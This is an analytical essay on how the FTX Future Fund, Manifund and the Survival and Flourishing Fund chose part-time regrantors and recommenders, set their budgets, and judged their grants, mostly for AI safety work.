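leopold and Beckstead first announced budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June the range started at $100,000, and most regrantors were near the bottom of it. A budget expired after about six months, with the main trial running from April to the end of September. Regrantors who spent theirs well could get more.

Regrantors worked alone and had to come up with their own ideas, deal with the grantees and answer for the quality of their decisions. They sent each recommendation to the staff, who checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. In one case the fund was proud of, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. Leach needed to answer an offer from a law firm,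 and he turned it down after the staff approved the grant within 24 hours.

The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported projects that a regrantor had started. EA Funds, by contrast, paid its managers by the hour, which gave them no reason to prefer approving a grant to rejecting it.

Paying for volume encourages people to spend, and paying for follow-on funding encourages them to find projects the staff will like. Follow-on funding is a fair test of quality if the staff are good judges, but rewarding it works against the aim of covering the staff's blind spots. A founder of Manifund, which took up regranting in 2023, suspected that the scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad, and started his own program with volunteers. The Future Fund did not publish its rates, so it's hard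 to say how much they influenced anyone.

### Most of the money came from a few people

By mid-June the fund had set aside more than $100 million for the program. Regrantors had used about $31 million of it, in 168 grants and investments. The average was about $185,000, but hardly any grant was near that size.

| Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million | about $18,000 |
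| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million | about $150,000 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million | about $2.1 million |

Many of the small grants paid for somebody's time. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research or study, mostly on AI safety. The largest grant listed, about a sixth of everything regrantors had given, was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit.

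Regrantors mattered more in AI than these totals suggest. They had made 60 of the Future Fund's 76 AI grants by then, worth $11 million of about $20 million. Another 15 came from the open call, and the staff made one on their own initiative. The choice of regrantors therefore mattered most to people seeking AI safety money from this fund.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. If there were exactly 100 regrantors, fewer than 50 people had made all 168 grants, averaging more than three grants and $600,000 per person. Some had spent their whole budgets and received more. At the pace of those first ten weeks, about a quarter of the money would have been unspent when the trial ended three and a half months later, though some of the inactive regrantors may have been working on something large.

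For the Future Fund this was a tolerable result. An inactive regrantor cost it almost nothing, because the budget expired unspent. The fund could afford to leave tens of millions of dollars idle, given that Bankman-Fried's wealth had at one point been estimated at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). A program with $2 million to hand out would be in a harder position if half of it went unspent. A six-month trial also shows, as an interview cannot, whether a busy person will do the work.

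Activity is a poor measure of judgement, though. A credulous regrantor will spend a budget faster than a careful one, and paying regrantors by volume makes this worse. To decide who deserved more money, the staff still had to judge whether the grants were good, and after ten weeks most of the projects had barely begun. Choosing many people loosely postponed the careful selection from April until someone asked for a second budget, when the staff at least had real grants to look at.

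The fund also had to decide at the outset which regrantors would get budgets of $100,000 and which would get millions. Eleven grants accounted for about three-quarters of the money, so the few regrantors who could make grants that big had far more influence than the others. The fund published its criteria for choosing regrantors but not its method for setting their budgets.

### How much freedom regrantors had

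The staff estimated that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. On that estimate, about $6 million depended on the staff trusting a regrantor's judgement over their own. They also thought they would not have known about most of the projects without the regrantors.

Together, the two estimates suggest that regrantors were most useful for finding projects. If so, the fund was right to look for unusual contacts and local knowledge, and a long test of grant evaluation would have measured a less important skill. But the staff saw each project after someone had found it, investigated it and argued for it. People who agree with a well-made case can easily believe that they would have reached the same view alone.

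After FTX failed, people who had taken part argued over who had controlled the money. In the comments on a post by Deogin (2022), *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*, Greg Colbourn wrote that a handful of people controlled most of the movement's funds. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought this was wrong about the Future Fund because it had many regrantors. Colbourn answered that the staff could veto any grant, so regrantors had influence but not control.

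Colbourn was one of the people without a budget. The fund approved 11 of his 21 recommendations, but these made up only 32% of the money he requested, so it evidently turned down some of his larger recommendations. He understood that people with budgets faced a lower bar. He seems to be the only grant recommender who has published such figures, and they fit the fund's description of "some deference".

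Charlie Guthmann described a more constrained regrantor, who had contacted him and seemed anxious to propose whatever the staff were most likely to accept. Guthmann was relying on a single conversation, but he pointed out that if others behaved the same way, the program had mainly widened the fund's advertising and filtered out the worst applications. The person may have been a grant recommender, who would have had good reason to guess at the staff's tastes. Colbourn also called himself a "regranter", despite having no budget.

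Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, had the opposite experience. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* she recalled that the fund's regrantors worked with "some but not much oversight". When her project ended early, her regrantor let her spend the remaining money on anything reasonable. These accounts don't show how often the staff refused a grant, and the fund didn't publish a refusal rate. But the formal veto seems to matter less than Colbourn thought. If a regrantor can expect approval within three days unless the grant looks harmful, they have most of the power in practice.

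Ozzie Gooen, the former LTFF guest manager, who had seen both systems, told Manifund in 2023 that he liked the LTFF's practice of averaging its managers' votes and did his best grantmaking in a team rather than alone.

### The fund's verdict on itself

In June the staff were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They considered the grants "pretty reasonable" and about as good as those they made in other ways. Few looked wasteful or harmful. They saw promising signs that regrantors were launching valuable new projects and bringing in capable new people, but thought it was too early to tell. They were inclined to continue the program in some form.

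Regranting had also taken less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even including setup. That figure covered only the hours of the four staff, so it naturally favoured a program that handed work to a hundred other people. Dominik Peters, a reader, asked whether a similar comparison in the update counted regrantors' time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped choose EA Funds' managers the year before, doubted that anyone could make a fair comparison, because an open call also takes up a great deal of applicants' time.

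The program's designers wrote this assessment about ten weeks into the main trial, relying largely on their own impressions of the grants. They did not report how the regrantors had done compared with the grant recommenders, which was the only comparison the lottery had made possible.

Parker Whitfill suggested in the comments that the fund could use its randomisation to find out which traits in a grantmaker lead to better grants. If some regrantors were bolder than others, for instance, the fund could see whether the bolder ones made better grants. Economists use a similar method to study sentencing. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so defendants who get a strict judge are otherwise much like those who get a lenient one, and economists can compare what becomes of the two groups to work out the effect of a harsher sentence.

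The comparison with judges is imperfect because regrantors found their own cases. A bold regrantor in Berkeley and a cautious one in Prague would see different projects, so a difference in their results might come from the projects rather than the regrantors. To separate the two, the fund would have had to send applications from a common pool to regrantors picked at random. It was considering something close to this, since its ideas for any future open call included leaving more of the reviewing to regrantors and outside contractors.

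Whitfill proposed two other methods. The fund could score applications and compare those just above the cut-off with those just below, or it could approve some grants at random. All three methods required the fund to assess both the rejected and the funded projects a few years later. This is sound advice, although the results would be noisy for a program in which most of the money went to 11 grants. None of the staff replied to him under the post.

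### The argument over the secret list

In March, Brian Tan, who had asked EA Funds for a public form a year earlier, asked the Future Fund whether it would announce its regrantors. Aschenbrenner replied that the fund had no plans to publish the list for now. In July, a reader called quinn wanted a directory of regrantors arranged by topic, with email addresses.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list of regrantors would bring them too many requests, and that the fund wanted them to use what they already knew rather than become ordinary grantmakers who handle applications. Ryan Carey worried that an applicant with a harmful project could go down the list until somebody said yes. This was a real danger with a hundred regrantors acting separately. Staff screening would catch some of these cases, but keeping the list secret made it difficult for such applicants to find regrantors to ask.

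Another commenter, Gavin, imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to tailor the perfect proposal to them. He also worried about flattery. In a movement where friends and colleagues are often the same people, a known regrantor would have to wonder whether every new acquaintance was after money. A former grantmaker had told him this was part of why they had moved on, and he expected to refuse the job himself if it were public. Some good candidates will therefore decline a public role. Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF was less sure that money was worse than the other things people in the movement want from each other, such as jobs and introductions.

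Gavin recognised that secrecy also had drawbacks, including nepotism, weak accountability and an incentive to socialise in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting the right person. He thought these were smaller. But he noted that the open call had given people without connections another way to apply, and the fund had no plans to run a second one soon. Zhang suggested that people hoping to train in AI safety apply to the LTFF instead. In October another reader, Carson Jones, was still wondering whether it was acceptable to seek out a regrantor, and inferred from the secrecy that it was not.

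The fund also kept some grants private. Deogin complained that it had funded one of his projects and then refused to list it on its website.

Gavin proposed a compromise in which regrantors would anonymously describe what they were looking for and attach a form. That would have helped applicants, but not outsiders who wanted to know whether the fund had chosen its regrantors well. The fund could have helped those outsiders with little downside by publishing the regrantors' names once the budgets had expired and there was nothing left to game, and by reporting at any time how many regrantors had come through the open form.

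Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund publishes each regrantor's name with every grant, so that the public can comment and hold regrantors to account. When Manifund launched in 2023, an anonymous reader asked whether it had given someone a $50,000 budget because of her relationship with a founder, a question no outsider could have raised about the Future Fund. The founder explained his reasons in public, and others found the attack on a named person hurtful.

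### The collapse

FTX failed in November 2022, weeks after the regranting trial was due to end. The Future Fund's staff, by then five people, resigned together. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues explained in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably not honour many grants it had already promised. They also had fundamental doubts about whether the business that financed the fund was legitimate. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud.

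The loss hurt people whom regrantors had encouraged to rely on the money. Elizabeth knew someone who had left a job and moved to another country because they believed the funding would continue. She had received $33,000 that summer and still had about a fifth of it. The bankrupt company had two years, until November 2024, to try to reclaim such grants through the courts. After that period ended, she offered to return the remainder anyway, but nobody answered her.

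None of this is evidence for or against the way the fund chose its regrantors, because they had been asked to judge projects, not the source of the money. But it cut short the attempt to find out how well the fund had chosen them. In June the staff had promised to wait until October and then review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. They do not seem to have published that review, or any results from the lottery. When Manifund adopted the model the following year, it cited the Future Fund's opinion that regranting was the most promising method the fund had tried. The staff had formed that opinion about ten weeks after the program expanded.

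## Manifund: how regrantors are picked and their budgets set

Manifund adopted the Future Fund's model in the summer of 2023 with about $2 million and a staff of two. Manifund had started that January as an offshoot of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, ran the program while still spending about 30% of his time on the betting site, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* from that year. Rachel Weinberg wrote the software. The program launched with 14 regrantors, with budgets from $50,000 to $400,000.

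### Who picked the first regrantors

An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the initial funding. When readers asked in the comments on Manifund's announcement who had chosen the regrantors, Chen explained that the donor had nominated those with $400,000 budgets and Manifund's staff had chosen those with $50,000. In the announcement, Manifund had written as if its staff had chosen all the regrantors, and described them as people who shared its values and prioritized preventing global catastrophes.

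Manifund did not publish how many regrantors received each amount. If every regrantor received one of the two amounts, $2 million would cover three or four large budgets and about ten small ones. The donor's nominees would then have controlled at least two-thirds of the money, even though staff picked most of the regrantors.

Chen and Weinberg, who had married a month earlier, also made themselves regrantors, each with a $50,000 budget, so that they could test the site as regrantors would use it. An anonymous reader attacked Weinberg's appointment as favouritism. She agreed that it looked bad, and wrote that nobody would hire her as a grantmaker elsewhere. She had at first told Chen she didn't want the role. But using the site had led her to fix many small problems, and she thought making her grants was better than leaving the money in a bank account. She also said they had told their main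 donor in advance.

One commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough to test the software, and suggested that a budget of that size could also serve as a trial for would-be grantmakers. Chen replied that $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's work, so it amounts to a single grant. He may be right about testing the site, but the suggestion has merit as a way to choose people. With the money for two small budgets, Manifund could have given ten candidates $10,000 each and watched them make a real grant decision in public.

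### Four ways in

Manifund's staff have invited many of its regrantors, but people can also apply through an open form on its website, and donors can nominate someone. In 2023, Manifund planned to give some successful applicants a budget and list others on the site without one, so that the public could donate money for them to grant.

Listing someone without a budget costs Manifund almost nothing and could let an unknown person build a record without first convincing the staff, but that person has to convince strangers to provide the money instead. Joel Becker, who became a regrantor that July, noticed only one person adding money to regrantors' budgets in the first program, and most of it went to Becker, who already had a budget. A newcomer without one would probably have waited a long time for funding.

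Nomination by a donor is a much stronger route to becoming a regrantor. In 2023 Manifund offered it to people who wanted to direct at least $100,000 in a year. In a later version of Manifund's regranting page, the figure is about $50,000, plus a 5% fee. According to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the nominee doesn't have to be on the site already, and Manifund has not published any test that a nominee must pass. Donors cannot veto a regrantor's grants, although Manifund can, so a donor's only control over which grants are made is the choice of regrantor.

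### How Manifund judged the first applicants

Fifteen people applied in the week after the launch. Manifund's *What we're funding week 1* reported that it had taken on two of them and shortlisted four more after speaking with many candidates. It mentioned no work test, references or anonymous grading.

The two were Renan Araujo and Becker. Manifund said it chose Araujo because he helped start new projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and because his contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America would show him opportunities that other grantmakers might miss. It chose Becker because he had organised several projects in the effective altruism movement and had many connections there. He was also the most profitable forecaster on Manifold.

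The forecasting record is the most objective item on that list, because Manifold's users either make or lose money when a question resolves. Another early regrantor thought Manifund had picked him for his forecasting record. But skill at forecasting is only moderate evidence of skill at regranting, because forecasters answer questions somebody else has written, while a regrantor has to notice an unknown researcher and decide whether to trust them.

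A shortage of money seems to have limited the number of regrantors more than a shortage of good candidates did. Manifund had a waitlist that included experts in catastrophe preparedness, European AI policy and campaigning for a pause in AI development, and it told Open Philanthropy that it received about one strong new application each week. Within 12 hours of the launch, Chen had asked another program, Lightspeed Grants, for $500,000. He wanted to spend about 60% of it on budgets for 5 to 20 "offbeat" people, who might have no connection with effective altruism, and about 30% on larger budgets for regrantors who had done well.

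Chen also hoped to discover future full-time grantmakers, and thought that finding three or four might make the whole program worthwhile. The Future Fund had the same goal. This goal is a reason to take chances on inexperienced people, since a regrantor whose first grants are mediocre may still prove talented.

### What Manifund looked for in 2025

When Manifund announced its first ten regrantors for 2025, it said it looked for good taste, enough time, contacts or knowledge that other regrantors lacked, and no easy access to other funding.

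**Taste.** Manifund compares regranting to hiring and to angel investing, which funds companies at their earliest stage. A good regrantor has been "early and right" before, and bets on people more than on their plans. A strict reading would exclude an admired researcher who had never spotted a promising person before others did. Manifund doesn't require grantmaking experience, and in 2023 Chen said that it might even prefer people without much. A record of hiring or mentoring could count instead.

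Several of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received Manifund grants or worked at organisations that had. Manifund names Tamay Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Marius Hobbhahn as examples. Staff know former grantees well and have seen whether they did what they promised. But someone who runs a project well may not be good at judging other people's, and a program that recruits its own grantees may gradually lose touch with people it has never funded.

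Manifund ideally wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants, or 60 hours a year, for a budget of $100,000 or more. Becker estimated that his first program, with half that budget, would have taken about 59 hours over roughly five months if he had not put in extra time for fun, so five hours a month looks like a minimum. Manifund also prefers people whose ordinary work brings them leads, such as managers rather than researchers.

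This criterion should exclude many of the best-known people in AI safety, but Manifund has not applied it strictly. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson reviewed three grants from before the 2025 program that he thought were a poor fit for it: $200,000 to the forecasting group Epoch AI, $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to the French organisation SaferAI. Together they make up more than a tenth of all the money Manifund's regrantors have given. Chen noticed that in each case one extremely busy regrantor had made a large grant to an established organisation.

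The regrantor for the Center for AI Safety grant was the center's own director, Dan Hendrycks. Richardson thought that the money might do good but that a donor who admired the center could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example because the project had launched only weeks before. Chen said that none of the three was necessarily a bad grant. He also admitted that famous people make it easier to raise money and make the program look more legitimate, although he didn't want to give that too much weight. Some regrantors may therefore be on the list partly to attract donors.

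**Coverage.** Manifund wants regrantors in different places, including San Francisco, Washington, London and China, and from a mix of subjects, types of organisation and rival AI companies. On this criterion, a candidate's value depends on who the other regrantors are. A fifth interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of AI models, might judge projects better than anyone in Delhi but add less, because the other four already hear of the same projects.

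Manifund's staff conceded that the first cohort was extremely centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, which they blamed on living there themselves. However, where someone lives may be a poor guide to what they will fund. One early regrantor lived in Latin America and wrote that this had "basically no effect" on his choices. Manifund described Araujo in terms of whom he knew and what he heard about through his work, which is a better test.

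In 2025, Manifund mostly did not invite professional grantmakers or people who can readily get a rich donor to act on their advice. This was because they would probably find funding for their favourite projects anyway, so giving them a budget might not change which projects get funded.

Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, an organisation that advises large donors. Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, so O'Gara could seldom use his job there to fund, for example, a promising student who needed $10,000. Longview might also be unwilling to endorse some projects publicly. A Manifund budget let him make small, quick or risky grants that Longview would not, and Manifund thought his grantmaking experience might help him achieve more with the money.

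The reasoning is sound, but O'Gara has provided no evidence for it. Manifund's public record lists no grants between April 2025 and June 2026 from him, Thiergart or Besiroglu, who were three of the first ten people Manifund announced. Perhaps they never took up their budgets, or their circumstances changed. Either way, Manifund's requirement that people have enough time did not prevent this gap in recorded grants.

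### What changed in 2026

For its 2026 program, Manifund reduced the criteria to "taste, dealflow, and hustle". A regrantor needs at least one, preferably more. Someone who hears about many projects might get a budget without a record of choosing successful ones, as might someone with excellent judgement who rarely meets new people.

Manifund also published a list of 34 people it would like to have, sorted by what they might bring.

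| Category | People named | Why Manifund wants them |
|---|---|---|
| Past regrantors | 8 | Their earlier grants look good |
| Others with good records | 4 | They have made good calls elsewhere |
| AI company employees | 6 | They have knowledge outsiders lack |
| Investors | 2 | Their skills overlap with a grantmaker's |
| Founders and successful grantees | 4 | They recognise good founders and know promising people |
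| Policy and advocacy | 5 | Past grants leaned towards technical research |
| People with interesting networks | 1 | They reach other fields, countries or age groups |
| "Take-havers" | 4 | They have good and unusual opinions about AI |

Many of the people on this list had agreed to serve when Manifund published it, but Manifund did not yet know whether many of the others were interested. It doesn't seem to have announced a final group since, so the list is better evidence of whom it wanted than of whom it appointed.

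Manifund clearly prefers people it knows. At least 15 of the 34 had already been Manifund regrantors (several appear under other headings), and four more are listed as successful grantees. Manifund admits it needs more people with different networks. The only person in that category, Noah Birnbaum, is on leave from college to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley. He may well know younger people than the others do, but he isn't far from Manifund's usual circles.

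Relying on past regrantors is reasonable in a program's fourth year, because Manifund can now review the grants they made. The Future Fund didn't last long enough to do this. For newcomers, though, the list contains mostly job titles and a line or two of praise, and Manifund still describes no test or formal comparison between candidates.

Manifund's attitude to professional grantmakers has changed more. It now wants to invite staff from the funders Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, arguing that even professionals find projects that are too small, too odd or off-topic for their employers. In 2025 it used that argument to justify one exception. The list still favours people without other ways to make grants, though it includes Oscar Delaney, who makes AI policy grants at Macroscopic. It has little overlap with Lightcone Commons' evaluators.

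Manifund also softened its position on busy people. It still suggests five hours a month but thinks a very busy person can do well if good opportunities come up at work. It doesn't mind controversial candidates, because it wants people who disagree with one another to make funding decisions. A committee might find such a person hard to work with, but a regrantor doesn't have to persuade colleagues.

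### How large the budgets are

Manifund has changed its mind about budgets several times, partly because it usually announces a program before it has all the money.

| Program | Regrantors | Starting budget each |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 at launch | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| 2025 | 10 at launch, 13 in all | $100,000 or more |
| 2026 plan, if it raises $2 million | 10 to 15 | $100,000 |
| 2026 plan, if it raises $5 million | 15 proven and 20 others | $200,000 or $50,000 |
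| 2026 list of wanted people, if it raises $2 million | 34 | $50,000 |

Under the larger 2026 plan, Manifund would give $3 million of its $5 million target to the 15 proven regrantors and $1 million to the other 20. It did not itemise the remaining $1 million, but it intends to give more to people who make exciting grants, and it asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs.

The list of people Manifund wants implies a different way to spend the smaller sum. Giving $50,000 to each of the 34 people would take $1.7 million, whereas the earlier plan was to give $100,000 each to 10 to 15 people. Manifund may expect many of the 34 to decline. If they all accept, it will be relying more on variety and less on its ability to pick the best dozen.

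Some regrantors later get much more than their starting budgets. From April 2025 to June 2026, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave about $450,000, and Becker gave about $351,000. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, gave about $214,000. Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla and Alexandra Bates each gave almost exactly $100,000. Nanda and Becker together directed about 40% of the money.

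Manifund's record does not separate staff top-ups from donors' contributions or any money left over from earlier years. Donors can give directly to a chosen regrantor's budget or to the whole program. Manifund uses donations to the whole program to add new regrantors and raise the budgets of those with strong track records.

Manifund defends top-ups to regrantors' budgets by comparing them to a betting market. Good forecasters win money and can then bet more, so their opinions count for more over time. Similarly, regrantors who make good grants should get more to give. But a bet is settled by whether the event happens, and no such event shows whether a $20,000 research grant was worthwhile. A regrantor's budget instead grows when Manifund or a donor thinks their grants look good. The comparison would be stronger if Manifund published how it decides on top-ups.

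### Bringing your own money

In 2026 Manifund began offering a place as a "self-funded regrantor" to anyone with at least $50,000 of their own to donate that year. These regrantors decide where their money goes, and Manifund signs the agreements, makes the payments and provides the charitable status that lets them support individuals, unregistered projects and companies. They can make investments and loans as well as grants, and any proceeds return to their account for further use.

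Most donors could not easily make these grants on their own. Many wealthy Americans donate through a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction when they pay in. Most of these funds support only established charities, so a researcher between jobs would first have to find a charity willing to receive the grant for them.

Manifund asks prospective members what they would like to fund and how much money they have, and it is most interested in people who hear of projects that its other regrantors miss. It doesn't list taste or a track record as a condition. Donors can therefore now join by bringing their own money, though they get a service and a title rather than control over anyone else's money. If they choose badly, they waste their own donation, but a harmful project would hurt other people no matter who funded it, so Manifund's checks on each grant still matter.

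The title of regrantor may matter too, because Manifund's regrantors often follow one another and outside funders sometimes treat their support as a good sign. A reader who sees a regrantor's name beside a grant may assume that Manifund chose the person for their judgement, even if the regrantor is spending their own money. Manifund could avoid this confusion by marking which regrantors are doing so.

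Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and that they had good judgement but little money they could readily spend. They now have more they can spend, so Manifund wants to ask them to pay part of their own budgets. It tried this with the AI researcher Leo Gao. According to *Find funding fast*, he asked for help with the logistics of very small grants and launched his program the same day. Manifund would still choose these regrantors for their knowledge and judgement, and their contributions would free money for regrantors who can't afford to contribute.

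### Joel Becker's case

Becker is the regrantor Manifund most often cites as a success, and he has written about what he got wrong. He dates his first stint to the second half of 2022, but he must mean 2023, because Manifund did not exist in 2022 and its page for its first program covers the second half of 2023.

Becker joined through the open call, in the week after the launch. He had previously run a selective fellowship, and Chen had taken part in it. Both men thought that Becker's skill in choosing fellows would carry over to choosing grantees. Chen could hardly have learned as much about Becker from an interview as he did from the fellowship, but this gave Becker, one of the first two people to get in by applying, an advantage that few applicants shared.

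Manifund gave Becker $50,000 to regrant. He expected his unusually large professional network to be his main strength, since he had no deep expertise in any one field. He planned to ask his contacts for names and to back people rather than projects. He made eight grants worth about $51,000, but only one came from asking his network, and the person who recommended that grantee had already given them money. Another grant, to Rob Long, depended on something Becker would have known without being a regrantor.

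Becker wasn't sure why his network had helped so little. He guessed that leads come from talking to people in person, and he had been unusually isolated in 2023. His contacts also weren't in the habit of looking for projects, and the budget may have been too small for the best ideas, such as persuading someone to start an organisation.

EA Funds, the Future Fund and Manifund have all treated a wide network as a qualification. Becker's experience is a small sample, but it suggests that they should ask how often a candidate has conversations in which projects come up, because a long list of contacts may produce few leads. Manifund's 2025 preference for people whose jobs supply leads is consistent with this.

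He was happier with his decisions. He was the first donor to nearly all his grantees, and most later received substantial money from others. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that received the largest share of his budget, had not yet done so when he wrote. It has since won support from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, and has five full-time staff. Later funding shows that better-resourced grantmakers came to share his opinion of a project, though it doesn't prove that the project did any good.

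Manifund brought him back each year, and in later years his work gave him more information for judging grants. When he funded Lyptus Research in 2026, he said colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. He joined METR in 2025 and has since moved to Anthropic, and he is on the list of people Manifund wants for 2026.

Manifund presents his career as proof that regranting develops people. Regranting may have helped him, but he went into AI research rather than becoming the kind of full-time grantmaker Chen had hoped to produce. Other funders recruit from Manifund's pool. *Find funding fast* describes a program for small AI safety grants that chose three Manifund regrantors, Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, as its initial reviewers.

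### The first $100,000 and the last

Manifund's main argument for part-time regrantors is still that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. It adds that part-timers keep their main jobs, while anyone good enough to make AI safety grants full-time would usually have to give up other valuable work.

Becker accepted most of this but doubted it would hold for larger budgets. A regrantor hears of few projects, so the early grants look unusually good and the later ones get worse quickly. He thought his own returns had dropped sharply after about $10,000. His grant to Long, which he had wanted to make from the start, was by far his best. After that he no longer had special information, and Manifund was relying only on his judgement.

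Budget size matters for selection because it can determine whether a regrantor does more good per dollar than a professional grantmaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each regrantor knows of $10,000 worth of outstanding grants that do five units of good per dollar and $40,000 worth of decent ones that do two. After that, they find only ordinary grants that do one. Suppose also that a professional's last grants do 1.5. A regrantor with $50,000 then averages 2.6 units per dollar, well above the professional's 1.5, but one with $200,000 averages only 1.4.

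On the same assumptions, twenty budgets of $50,000 do almost twice as much good as five of $200,000. They still do more good if the extra fifteen people are only half as effective as the best five. If returns fall this fast, a program should spend less effort on finding the best people and more on finding many decent ones who know different things.

Chen disagreed with Becker about how fast the quality of a regrantor's grants falls as they give more. He thought that most regrantors with $50,000 could give away $200,000 to $500,000 a year effectively, and noted that many had written that they would have given more if they could. Becker partly conceded the point. His later grants would have been worse than his first, but still good enough to make. He would happily have given his existing grantees another $150,000, and he had passed up more than $200,000 of larger grants he wanted to make. Like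 Abramovitch, he felt comfortable handling about $1 million part-time.

He remained doubtful about other regrantors. More than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to just three recipients: MATS, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the LTFF. He thought none of them needed a regrantor to discover them. A commenter replied that a matching offer had drawn money to the LTFF, which reasonably explains the LTFF's funding but not that of MATS or Apollo Research.

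The 2025 program shows a similar pattern. Three recipients received about a third of the money. One, Lyptus Research, is the kind of young group Manifund hopes to find, but the other two, Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure, were both well known in AI safety. Nanda alone gave Forethought $200,000, although he had asked it to apply. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems hide their intentions, but in December 2025 he gave half of his remaining budget to Lightcone, noting that this was not what he had wanted the money for.

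These grants may have been excellent, but they don't depend much on private knowledge, which is Manifund's main reason to expect a part-timer to beat a professional. Its policy of giving successful regrantors more money is in some tension with its argument about the first $100,000. The two are consistent only if good regrantors keep hearing of new projects, as Becker seems to have done once his job involved testing AI models, or if they judge even well-known organisations better than professionals do.

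### Timaeus as evidence

Manifund's favourite evidence that it picks good regrantors is a set of 2023 grants to the founders of Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave a total of $143,000, the group's first research funding. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave the most. He had mentored the group's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about him that other funders did not.

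Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had been an early stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold, to about $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting in its whole history.

The figure depends on what a later funder was willing to pay, and part of the $160 million presumably reflects what Resolution brought to the merger. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its next funding without Manifund, and that the grants mainly let the work start several months sooner. Hoogland agrees that the grants saved months, and believes that having public supporters helped him raise money afterwards.

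The case is also better evidence about Hubinger than about the other three. Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement. Following a better-informed colleague can be wise, but it puts one good judgement on several people's records, so anyone comparing regrantors should give most of the credit to whoever acted first.

Manifund chose this example from the 201 projects its regrantors have backed because it did so well. If one in 200 plausible young projects becomes a huge success, regrantors who are no better than chance at telling which would still have about a 63% chance of backing at least one. Manifund argues that a few successes can justify the whole program. That may be true of the grants' value, but a program whose regrantors had only ordinary judgment would often have a success too.

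A fairer test would include the people Manifund did not appoint. In 2023 it had a waitlist of candidates it considered qualified but could not afford. It could have asked each of them which grants they would make with $50,000, then compared those projects a few years later with the ones its regrantors chose. It could still do this with applicants for 2026. Outsiders can already start evaluating the regrantors it did appoint, because Manifund publishes all 331 of their grants with names, amounts and often reasons.

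## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: how recommenders are invited and then weighted

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) selects recommenders in two stages. The organisers first invite a small group to evaluate that round's applications. The donor, who in the main rounds since 2024 has been Jaan Tallinn alone, then decides how much weight to give each person's advice, so a recommender can be invited and still end up with almost no influence. Nobody knows how much money a recommender will steer until the round is nearly over, whereas a Manifund regrantor starts with a known budget.

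### The invitation

SFF publicly explains how it invites recommenders in one sentence. In the FAQ of the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the organisers tell recommenders that they draw up a list of candidates with the round's funders and invite people from it. The FAQ mentions no application form, test, interview or reference check. It doesn't explain who proposes names, what qualifies someone for the list, whether Tallinn can remove someone from it, or how many people decline.

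Lightspeed Grants, a related program that Oliver Habryka's organisation ran in 2023 with Tallinn as its main funder, was slightly more open about how it chose its evaluators. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* says that the program and its funders together chose about five evaluators for their "general reasoning ability and networks including applicants/references". Applicants could tell from this that Lightspeed valued general judgement over expertise in one field and saw knowing applicants as an advantage. SFF's FAQ gives no such criteria.

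SFF uses small panels of recommenders. It had six in late 2021, according to a summary of the *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), and reported the same number two years later (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It has used twelve since 2024.

| Round | Recommenders | Money recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 6 | $9.6 million | $1.6 million |
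| Second half of 2023 | 6 | $9.2 million | $1.5 million |
| 2024 | 12 | $19.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 2025 | 12 | $34.3 million | $2.9 million |
| 2026 Main Round (planned) | 12 | $14 million to $28 million | $1.2 million to $2.3 million |

SFF held two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has held one main round a year since, as its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows. It doubled the panel when it switched to one round, so the average amount of money per recommender stayed about the same until 2025, when Tallinn gave far more than SFF had forecast.

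SFF tells applicants that recommenders change every round, but some return. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders. Three of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, served again in 2025, and Mowshowitz returned in 2026.

Rotation stops a few people from becoming permanent gatekeepers whom every applicant has to please. It also means SFF must teach newcomers an unusual method each year, and nobody is responsible for remembering what a grantee promised last time.

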